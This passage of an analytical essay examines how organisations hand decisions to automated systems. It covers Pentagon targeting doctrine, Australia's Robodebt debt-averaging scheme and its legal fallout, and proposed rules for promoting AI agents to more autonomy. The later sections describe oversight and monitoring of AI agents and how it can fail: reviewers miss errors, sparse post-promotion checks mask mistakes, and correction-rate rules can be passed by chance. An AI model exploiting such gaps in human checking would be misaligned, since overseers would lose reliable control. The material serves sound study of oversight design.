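Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to delegate more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 anticipates a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for the refund desk, live supervision would replace prior review. A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice, while the doctrine passage concerns future systems.

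According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders of a new programme for autonomous weapons wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand. Combat is a more demanding test than a demonstration, but the result depends on which outcomes the military counts. Patriot would have passed in 2003 if it had been judged only on its record against ballistic missiles.

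### The American and Chinese statements

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed, when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026). China's account contained a more general line, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

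Even a written promise of human involvement would permit a great deal. People were involved in both Patriot shootdowns. In one, the crew followed its training, and in the other, a tactical director gave an order that had an unintended effect. A more useful agreement would specify which decisions need a person's approval and what that person must be able to see and stop. But it would be hard to verify, because a crew can change a battery from semi-automatic to automatic mode by turning a switch, and the other side could not see which mode it was in.

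## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the readiness of public institutions

Robodebt was an automated scheme for reclaiming Australian welfare payments. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The officials who ran it had more than four years to catch a mistake, compared with about a minute for Patriot crews, and some of them knew before it began that government lawyers doubted its legality. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. Its overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, follows the scheme from a proposal in late 2014 to its end in November 2019.

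### How averaging produced a debt

Australian law bases many welfare payments on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings as they go. Employers give the tax office only a total for each employee and the period it covers. They did not have to state that period more precisely than the financial year, so a job that lasted six weeks could look like one that lasted twelve months.

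The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, divided the employer's total evenly:

averaged fortnightly income = total reported by the employer / number of fortnights in the period

If the average exceeded the income a person had reported for a fortnight and was high enough to reduce the benefit, the department presumed it had overpaid. The person then had to prove otherwise.

Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight (all sums are in Australian dollars). Recipients keep the full benefit if they earn up to $100 a fortnight, and lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above that. A warehouse worker earns $1,600 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. The job ends, and from January to June the worker claims the benefit for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The employer correctly tells the tax office that the worker earned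 $20,800 in the financial year.

| January to June | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $20,800/26 = $800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($800 − $100) = $150 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $350 = $4,550 |

The department also added a 10% penalty, which brings the demand to $5,005.

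Averaging could also miss real debts. Someone who earned nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next, but reported no income for either, would owe $50 under these rules. Their average income is $100 a fortnight, which is within the free amount, so averaging would show no debt. The method works for people with steady wages all year, but they are the least likely to need benefits for part of the year. According to *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who prepared a report for the Royal Commission, the method suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

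In *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Richard Glenn (2017) described the case of Ms C, who had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. The online system charged her $4,386.09. One of her former employers had closed and another had archived its records. She asked for a reassessment in November 2016, but in December a debt collector demanded the full amount. When staff recalculated the debt by hand in January, it fell by 88%, to $507.55.

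Robodebt did not use machine learning. Averaging was a fixed rule that clerks could apply with a calculator, and they had occasionally done so for years. Checking the software's arithmetic would have revealed no errors.

### From checking discrepancies to presuming debts

Before 2015, comparisons of welfare and tax records found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed income averaging only after the officer had tried every other way of finding the real figures.

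The new process left out the employer. The department wrote to recipients, telling them to go online and confirm or correct their income. If they did not respond, it averaged the tax data. It could ask people to account for earnings from five years earlier, although it had told them on its own website to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to use the website. The department did not warn people who confirmed online that the annual total was right that it would then spread that total over the year.

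This resembles level 6 on the ten-level scale, except that the person accused of owing money held the veto. That person was not trained to check the calculation and may no longer have lived at the address on the letter.

| Stage | Who calculated the debt | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Staff, normally from payslips or payroll records | About 20,000 a year |
| Pilot, 2015 | Staff, from tax data if nobody replied | 2,600 people |
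| Interim process, from July 2015 | Staff, by averaging if the reply was missing or incomplete | 100,000 |
| Limited online release, July 2016 | Software | About 1,000 people |
| Full online release, September 2016 | Software | 20,000 notices a week |

In its final form, the scheme sent as many notices in a week as staff had once investigated in a year. The department expected to handle 783,000 cases in 2016–17, 39 times as many as before.

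Robodebt was formally delegated in stages, but the results of one stage did not determine whether the next went ahead. A cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the start of the pilot to April, although Glenn's report places the pilot before the approval. The interim process began on 1 July, before the final report on the pilot, which is dated 25 August. The Royal Commission found that nobody had properly evaluated either the pilot or the interim process before the full release.

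The pilot tested two ways of organising the calculation, a new letter, and whether people would accept the tax office's figures. About 70% of cases ended in a debt, averaging $2,546. Only 40% of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax data. The department could therefore expect to decide about 80% of cases on tax data alone. In January 2017, its own figures showed that 76% of people in the online scheme (99,404 recipients) had debts based on averaging.

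The results that Glenn lists include no comparison between the debts and payroll records, so they cannot show how many debts were right. The department noted that only 2% of people had appealed, below its normal rate. This figure is as ambiguous as a low override rate among clerks, because people also fail to appeal when they never received the letter or cannot follow the calculation. By the time of the pilot report, officers had decided eight of the 45 appeals and changed the debt in seven. Eight is a small number and most of the corrections were slight, but such a high share of changes was reason enough to check a random sample of debts.

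Even good results from the interim process would have done little to justify full release. Everyone who replied during that stage had spoken to an officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the figures. The 100,000 cases were also the next riskiest after those that staff had already investigated. The full release removed the officer and added the cases least likely to involve a real debt. Glenn concluded that the project team had failed to recognise how much these differences mattered.

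### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

The first warning came in late 2014, before the first stage began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Policy staff added that the resulting debts could be wrong. In February 2015 ministers, including Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, were told in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March, the cabinet proposal said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.

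The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the proposal, but it found no corrupt conduct by Morrison. Asking parliament for the change would have been awkward because it meant rewriting the rules for payments that people had received years earlier.

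Practical warnings preceded the full release in September 2016. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when an employer appeared under two names. Nobody had tested the screens with users, because the department had scheduled that for 2017. The government had announced that a package of measures, of which the scheme was the largest part, was expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, and those savings depended on doing without staff. It extended the scheme to more tax years in two successive mid-year budget updates.

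Within months, newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The main association of community welfare groups wrote to the minister in December 2016 explaining the fault in averaging. The department paused the online system in January and made real improvements, but kept the averaging rule. It restored the phone number, gave people 28 days to respond instead of 21, sent complex cases to staff and stopped adding the penalty automatically for people who replied.

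While Glenn was investigating, Social Services gave him a new in-house legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or court decision. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely said the process had changed since then. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It judged the conduct of both Wilson and Withnell serious and corrupt, but did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

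In April 2017 Glenn reported that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. By that standard, a false debt counts as accurate if the person charged doesn't respond. He also recommended that the department fully evaluate the scheme before expanding it, and then expand it gradually. Ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, and the scheme resumed.

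Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, cancelled some debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services obeyed each ruling but kept averaging other recipients' income. It did not appeal, so no higher body settled the point, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not rely on them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that the method was not permissible, but officials never had it finalised.

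Two Federal Court lawsuits eventually forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. In the first, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis in the applicant's case. The department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. The Solicitor-General's advice arrived in September, and on 19 November the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

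### Refunds, compensation and unfinished reform

In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel what others still owed. A class action brought further compensation through a settlement of about $112 million. Justice Murphy (2021) approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, where he put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

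The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the applicants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to reopen the settlement. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a second settlement worth up to $548.5 million on top of the first (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Of this, $475 million is for compensation, including $35 million for the company that funded the litigation. People who repaid unlawful debts can take a fixed $1,750, and those who can show greater losses may apply for more. A new category covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt contributed to the death. The court expects the last payments in July 2028, 13 years after the interim process began.

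Legal reform has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language notices and published business rules. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government had accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, by November 2023, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. Brookes, in *Robodebt ruins*, reported funding of more than $10 million for the framework and for reviving the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog that an earlier government had abolished. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* describes a public consultation that drew over 40 submissions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to cabinet procedure and to agencies' dealings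 with the Ombudsman are complete.

Agencies have continued to automate decisions. In November 2025 the government made it compulsory to use a software tool to decide how much support older people receive at home or in care. Human assessors collect the information, the software classifies the person, and the assessors cannot override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports an Ombudsman investigation and 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors use their judgement again, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported. According to the same article, the information commissioner's office found that only four of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

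A government bill on disability support would go further by letting computers make decisions that require discretion or evaluation. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, criticised the bill for having so few safeguards and wanted it to specify which decisions are safe to automate. In mid-2026 the government gave the attorney-general the task of developing rules for federal agencies. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a rival plan on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would make the Royal Commission's two main proposals on automation mandatory. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to introducing such safeguards.

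### Six conditions an outsider could test

The history suggests six conditions a public body should meet before it automates decisions about people's money or rights. An outsider can test each one without understanding the software.

| Condition | Test before the next stage | What happened at Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful authority | A lawyer outside the agency signs an opinion on the exact rule | In-house advice cast doubt on the rule, and the cabinet proposal left it out |
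| A named decision owner | One official certifies the error rate and receives every adverse ruling | One department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the law |
| Capacity to handle disputes | The agency has enough staff for the disputes seen in the pilot | It had to hire large numbers of temporary staff |
| Records that permit reconstruction | Someone outside the team recalculates a random sample of decisions | Debt notices did not explain the calculation |
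| Independent power to stop the system | A body outside the agency can suspend all decisions made under the rule | The Ombudsman could only recommend, and the tribunal cancelled debts one at a time |
| Means of repair | Staff find, correct and refund a set of test cases by a deadline | Refunds began only after the scheme ended |

Capacity for disputes is the easiest to calculate. The number of full-time staff required is

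*S* = *Nqh*/*w*

where *N* is the number of notices a week, *q* the share of people who get in touch, *h* the hours each one takes, and *w* the hours in a working week. With 20,000 notices, the pilot's 40% response, an assumed half-hour per contact and a 38-hour week, *S* is about 105. If one recipient in ten also disputes the debt and each dispute takes an assumed three hours, the department needs another 158 people. It could have made this estimate in 2015, and the answer would have reduced the expected savings.

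The condition on legality requires an outside lawyer because the agency's own lawyers work for the people who want the project. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report, the Royal Commission found that pressure had influenced the author of the 2017 opinion. A favourable opinion is also worth little if officials can leave an unfavourable one in draft. The Royal Commission recommended that they finalise a draft within three months or record why they did not.

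Whoever has the power to stop the system needs honest information to use it well. Even if Glenn had been able to suspend Robodebt in 2017, he probably would not have, given what officials told him. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman and wider powers to obtain information. Records also matter long after a decision. The commission had to reconstruct much of the history from emails because direct evidence was scarce, and the second settlement was based on documents that nobody had produced in the original lawsuit.

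Repair involves more than repaying the money. While Ms C was disputing her debt, an officer closed her case by mistake, and she received a letter saying she owed nothing, which was also wrong. A rehearsal with a few dozen cases would show whether a correction reaches the payment system, the debt collector and the person concerned.

### Existing measures of institutional readiness

The best-known academic treatment of institutional readiness is *Aligning technology and institutional readiness* (2019), by the sociologists Andrew Webster and John Gardner. They studied regenerative medicine, which includes treatments made from living cells, and argued that a technology can be ready long before hospitals can use it. Their eight categories of institutional readiness cover demand for the technology, strategic focus, its relative need and benefit, ways of valuing it, people assigned to enable its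 adoption, receptivity, capacity to adapt, and sustained routine use.

These categories help explain why a hospital fails to take up a good treatment, but they are less suited to deciding whether an agency should have power over people who cannot go elsewhere. Human Services had a strategy, a project board, a risk plan and strong demand for Robodebt, so it might have scored well on several categories while lacking legal authority. An agency's willingness to adopt a system is also no evidence that it would be willing to withdraw it.

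Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties, like those in Article 14, do not yet apply.

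The suspension duty is valuable, but it relies on the deployer recognising the risk, and Human Services denied that there was one. Six months of logs would also be too little for debts that surface years later, unless another law required the agency to keep logs for longer. More fundamentally, Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, but its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A readiness test for public bodies should therefore depend on how a decision affects people, whatever technology produces it.

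In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) proposes a maturity model that measures the gap between who may decide on paper and who decides in practice. An organisation would compare its decision logs with its official structure, map informal influence and question staff in a structured way. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to endorse the score independently. The model includes a six-level scale for self-assessment. Robodebt had such a gap, since Social Services was responsible for the law while Human Services carried on as if its own view were enough. But a small gap does not guarantee good decisions, because an organisation can follow its official structure perfectly and still act unlawfully.

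Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, reject a single scale in favour of eight dimensions with five levels each. They derived the dimensions, which include the scope of the AI's authority, traceability and human oversight, from interviews with 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering. A higher level is not necessarily better. They hypothesize that trouble comes from a mismatch, such as wide authority with weak oversight. Robodebt fits that description, since the department removed staff from the process as it expanded the number of decisions, but one matching case does not test the hypothesis.

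| Instrument | Who scores it | On what evidence | Validated against outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and Gardner | No assigned assessor, in practice the adopting institution | Judgements about needs, resources and routines | No |
| Article 26 | The deployer, subject to checks by national authorities | Assigned staff, monitoring, logs and incident reports | No, the duties do not yet apply |
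| Shariff | The organisation, with three functions endorsing the result | Decision logs, network analysis and structured questioning | No, a pilot is planned |
| Bosch and colleagues | The organisation or a researcher | Placement on eight five-level scales | No, the authors leave this to later work |

Validating maturity levels would mean scoring many agencies before they automate, then checking whether those with higher scores made fewer wrong decisions or corrected them faster. Until someone does this, a regulator has better grounds for asking to see an agency rehearse issuing refunds than for asking about its maturity level.

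### Green's proposal

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agency that chose the system to the employee who uses it.

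Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

Under Robodebt, recipients were supposed to catch the errors. Green's first step would have required the department to show that people received the letters, understood them and could correct a wrong figure. In a pilot, 60% of people did not get in touch, which was evidence that recipients could not be relied on to do this. His second step would have shown the averaging rule to people with no stake in the savings. This might have mattered more, because outsiders who could see the rule often found the flaw quickly. An article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former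 tribunal member, helped to prompt the request for the 2018 legal opinion.

Cost is a serious objection to Green's proposal. A small agency may have nobody who can design an experiment, and the results could go out of date as staff turn over, skills fade or the software changes. But an adequate test sometimes takes little work. Human Services could have drawn 1,000 debts at random from the interim stage and obtained the payroll records. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, this would have taken existing staff less than three weeks, although employers would have needed longer to reply. If 10% of the sampled debts had proved false, the true rate would have been between about 8% and 12%, a range narrow enough for deciding whether to go on.

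Whether delay is a serious objection depends on what the system is for. Robodebt was pursuing debts up to five years old, so another six months would have cost the government little. With emergency payments, every month of testing leaves people waiting for money they need. Human decisions are also often slow and wrong, so an agency that requires evidence only for the automated system may keep a worse human process. One answer is to require less evidence when software can only approve claims and a person handles every possible refusal. The government can limit its losses from mistaken approvals by capping each payment, whereas a mistaken debt falls on someone who may have no savings or payslips.

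## Promotion rules for AI agents in software and office work

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as producing text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives examples of tools that let an agent run code, call other companies' software or message other agents. Because an agent chooses its own steps, an organisation has to decide how far to trust it largely from its record, whereas a lawyer could have judged Robodebt's one fixed rule before the first letter went out.

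The owner can set permissions for each tool. An office agent might be allowed to read a shared folder but not change it, draft emails but not send them, or pay only invoices under £500. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang distinguish what an agent can do from how much it works without its user. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has narrow powers and a lot of autonomy, while one that has a web browser and a code editor but constantly consults its user has broader powers and less autonomy. The refund shop could likewise give its program more authority by widening the range of cases or by relaxing the review.

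### Five roles for the user

Feng and his co-authors define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, and acts on its own suggestions only after approval | Plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own tasks in parallel | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
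| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work over long periods | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or meets a specified risk | Gives or refuses the go-ahead in those cases |
| 5 | Observer | Works with full autonomy | Monitors, and can shut the agent down in an emergency |

Suppose a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user searches for reports while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and still does the data analysis. At level 3, the user can only comment on the plan, and the agent rewrites it.

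This scale has no single point where decision authority passes to the machine, unlike the older ten-level scale. A level 2 agent may already carry out some tasks without approval. At level 4, what the agent may do without approval depends almost entirely on the list of specified risks. If the list omits emails to customers, the agent can send them without asking.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the levels to classify the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts them with scales based on the agent's own role or task performance. Feng and his co-authors also propose that an independent body issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves, but they leave the choice of level to the developer and give no rule for moving from one to the next.

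### Separate scores for capability and permission

A company may not want to leave a capable agent unsupervised, so *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent separate scores for capability and permission. Zheng, Dong and colleagues work for the oil company ExxonMobil and designed the scheme to fit its internal reviews of AI projects. Both scores have five levels. Capability runs from C1, for a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation.

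| Permission | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
| A2 | Advise, while people take every action |
| A3 | Carry out work with several steps under supervision |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| A5 | Make operational decisions within policies that people set in advance |

Reviewers score capability first, because it limits how much permission an agent can have. An agent at capability level C4 can have at most permission level A4. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at the highest permitted level is acceptable and, if it isn't, consider lower levels. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the application.

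When a user asks, one ExxonMobil agent finds gaps in drilling sensor data, reads system logs to diagnose the cause, and can start a job that fills in the missing data. This planning qualifies it for C4, but the company allows it only A3, so a supervisor approves consequential actions. A badly run job could corrupt other systems that use the data.

Another agent helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but may only advise (A2), because nobody can check its answers against an independent record, and engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

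These are sensible reasons for holding an agent back, but they depend heavily on the people supervising it. Zheng and colleagues expect a human reviewer to be able to catch a flawed recommendation. That should be tested, given the radiologists who followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. An engineer who relies on the agent to search the reports may never see the one it missed. The company describes the data agent's repairs as reversible but warns that they could lower data quality silently, in which case nobody would know to reverse them.

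A3 also covers both actions that a person approves beforehand and unapproved actions that somebody can reverse or whose harm the company can limit. Two agents could therefore both be at A3 although only one has decision authority. To move an agent up, the company would "build confidence" and improve its ability to undo mistakes, but Zheng and colleagues set no threshold for either.

### The Digital Apprentice as an algorithm

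*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out conditions for moving an agent between levels. The agent has a separate state for each skill, so it could pay invoices alone while still drafting contracts for approval.

| State | What the agent may do | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe people at work, with no output | Guides what the agent infers |
| L0, sandbox | Produce isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
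| L1, draft | Produce work intended for real use | Approves each output before it has any outside effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carry out the skill under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

The move from Pre-L0 to L0 needs only a period of observation and a person's authorisation. After that, the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the skill's outputs into consecutive windows of *N* outputs.
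2. For each window *t*, calculate the correction rate ρ(*t*), which is the number of outputs that needed human correction divided by *N*.
3. Check that ρ(*t*) is lower than it was three windows earlier, and no higher than a fixed limit τ.
4. If the organisation has a validated tool for scoring quality, check that at least a share *p* of the outputs reach a minimum score.
5. If the skill passes these checks, promote it one state, but only once a person has authorised the promotion.
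6. Demote the skill automatically if the correction rate exceeds a second limit, or if the work becomes too unlike what the agent has handled before. To regain its state, the skill must pass steps 3 to 5 again.

As a formula, a skill moves up if and only if

ρ(*t*) < ρ(*t* − 3), and ρ(*t*) ≤ τ, and *q*(*t*) ≥ *p*, and a person authorises it

where *q*(*t*) is the share of outputs with an acceptable quality score. The agent cannot promote itself, but the software can demote it without waiting for anyone.

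Suppose an agent matches suppliers' invoices to orders and schedules the payments. The numbers in this example are invented. Each window has 50 invoices. Promotion requires a correction rate of no more than 4%, and at least 95% of outputs must reach the minimum quality score. The agent moves down one state if its correction rate exceeds 10%.

| Window | State | Corrections | Correction rate | Acceptable quality score | Result |
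|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | 6 | 12% | 88% | No earlier window to compare |
| 2 | L1 | 4 | 8% | 90% | No earlier window to compare |
| 3 | L1 | 3 | 6% | 92% | No earlier window to compare |
| 4 | L1 | 2 | 4% | 92% | Fails on quality |
| 5 | L1 | 1 | 2% | 98% | Passes, and the finance manager authorises L2 |
| 6 | L2 | 2 | 4% | 96% | Stays at L2 |
| 7 | L2 | 6 | 12% | 86% | Automatic return to L1 |

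In window 7, a large supplier changed the layout of its invoices and the agent began adding the tax twice. Demotion is automatic, so the agent goes back to prior review even if the manager is on holiday.

Requiring an agent to improve on an earlier window has odd effects. An agent that never needs a correction can never be promoted, since zero is not lower than zero. In the example, one correction in window 8 would block promotion because window 5 also had one, while two in window 10 would satisfy the rule because window 7 had so many. An agent can also pass by chance. If its correction rate stays at 4%, a window of 50 has about a 40% chance of having fewer corrections than the one three windows earlier. A limit on the correction rate over several windows would be simpler and harder to pass by luck.

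A single window is also weak evidence. If the manager finds one error in 50 invoices, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 9%, or 13% if the manager notices only 70% of errors. A manager who authorises L2 on this record accepts the risk that the true error rate is close to or above the demotion limit.

The more serious weakness is that people make fewer corrections after promotion, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. A person sees every output at L1, but people step in only for exceptions at L2. Suppose staff check ten of the 50 invoices in window 7. On average they will find one or two of the six errors, so the recorded correction rate will be about 2% and the agent will stay at L2. Dividing the corrections by the ten invoices checked, rather than all 50, would remove the bias, but staff would still have only about a 34% chance of finding the two errors needed to trigger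 demotion. The other trigger, for unfamiliar work, might catch the new layout if the software recognises it as unfamiliar.

Between L1 and L2, the company could have a stage in which the agent acts alone and people check every output afterwards. This would give the company a reliable correction rate. Utah's original plan for Doctronic had such a stage.

### The HAIF decision matrix

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, gives more weight to the task itself. A team rates how structured the task is, how easily somebody can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and the AI's record on that type of task. A matrix then gives a default tier.

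At Tier 1, a person does the work with AI support. At Tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards. At Tier 4, the AI works independently within set limits, with periodic audits.

| Structure, ease of verification and record | Minor consequences | Medium consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
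| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| No record | Tier 1 pilot | Tier 1 pilot | No AI |

Where an error could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, the AI always stays at the prior-review stage, however good its record. Weber and Taneja's formula has no such limit. An organisation using it could set stricter limits for dangerous skills, but the formula doesn't require this.

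Bara recommends at least three work cycles before promotion from Tier 1 to Tier 2, then five more for Tier 3 and eight more for Tier 4. The error rate must stay below the tier's limit, with no critical errors, and the team must confirm that it has enough people for the checking the new tier requires. An agent is demoted immediately after a critical error, two cycles over the limit, or a finding that the team can no longer keep up with the checking. Any team member can trigger a demotion without approval.

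Counting cycles instead of outputs means that some teams will have much less evidence than others. A team that generates five software tests per cycle will have seen 25 after five cycles. Even if all 25 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 11%. Another team might see thousands of outputs in five cycles.

An invented case in Bara's paper has a similar problem. A team checks two of five AI-generated tests and finds them correct, but one of the other three is faulty. In response, the team raises its sampling rate from 15% to 25%, although 25% of five tests is fewer than the two it had already checked. With so few outputs, checking all of them would be safer and take little extra work.

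HAIF gives more attention than the other proposals to the people who check the AI's work. Every output needs a named human owner. Teams must set aside time for review, which Bara puts at 30–60% of the original human effort for Tier 2 work. For tasks at Tier 2 or above, staff must sometimes do the work without AI to preserve their skills. Bara acknowledges that teams may drop some of these measures under pressure, when they need them most.

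### What the proposals test

| Proposal | Condition for more authority | Measures the overseer? | Measures the institution? | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and co-authors | None, the developer chooses | No | No | Illustrative scenarios |
| Zheng and colleagues | Acceptable risk, within the limit set by capability | No | Partly, through a risk review | Two deployed agents, with no published error rates |
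| Weber and Taneja | Correction rate, quality score and authorisation | Recommends seeded checks, but not as a condition | No | A small pilot with no reported promotions or demotions |
| Bara | Cycles, error rate and capacity to check | Recommends planted errors for experienced teams, but not as a condition | Partly, through the capacity check | An invented scenario |

Weber and Taneja's pilot used one language model to write answers and another to score them, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system captured a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when requests moved to a new topic, and returned to 0.957 when the software switched technique. The scores came before any human check, and the pilot reported no confidence intervals. The results are some evidence that software can detect a change in quality and respond, but the pilot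 didn't test whether the promotion rule identifies agents that can safely work unsupervised.

None of the four makes the reviewers' success at catching errors a condition for promotion. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, shows with a simple model why that matters. If an agent gets a share *s* of its work right and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, the share of delivered work that is correct is

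*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*

If an agent gets two-thirds of its work right and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 90% of the delivered work is correct. A manager who promotes the agent based on that figure and removes the reviewers will see errors rise from 10% to 33%. Azevedo calls this masking and argues that an agent's authority should depend on the quality of its work before correction.

A correction rate comes closer to that than a count of customer complaints, but it leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. In this example, the correction rate would be 23%, while the agent's true error rate is 33%. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this problem, which they could fix by dividing the correction rate by the share of errors that reviewers catch and adding a minimum score on a seeded-error test to the formula.

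### How people supervise a coding agent

Users change agents' permissions without following a formula. The best published data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can turn this requirement off.

Anthropic measured how often people let the agent run with full automatic approval, using all interactive sessions by users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic also measured how often users interrupted the agent per turn, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

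Experienced users approve fewer individual actions, but Anthropic concludes that they are not necessarily giving up oversight, because they watch the work and step in when needed. The company believes good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

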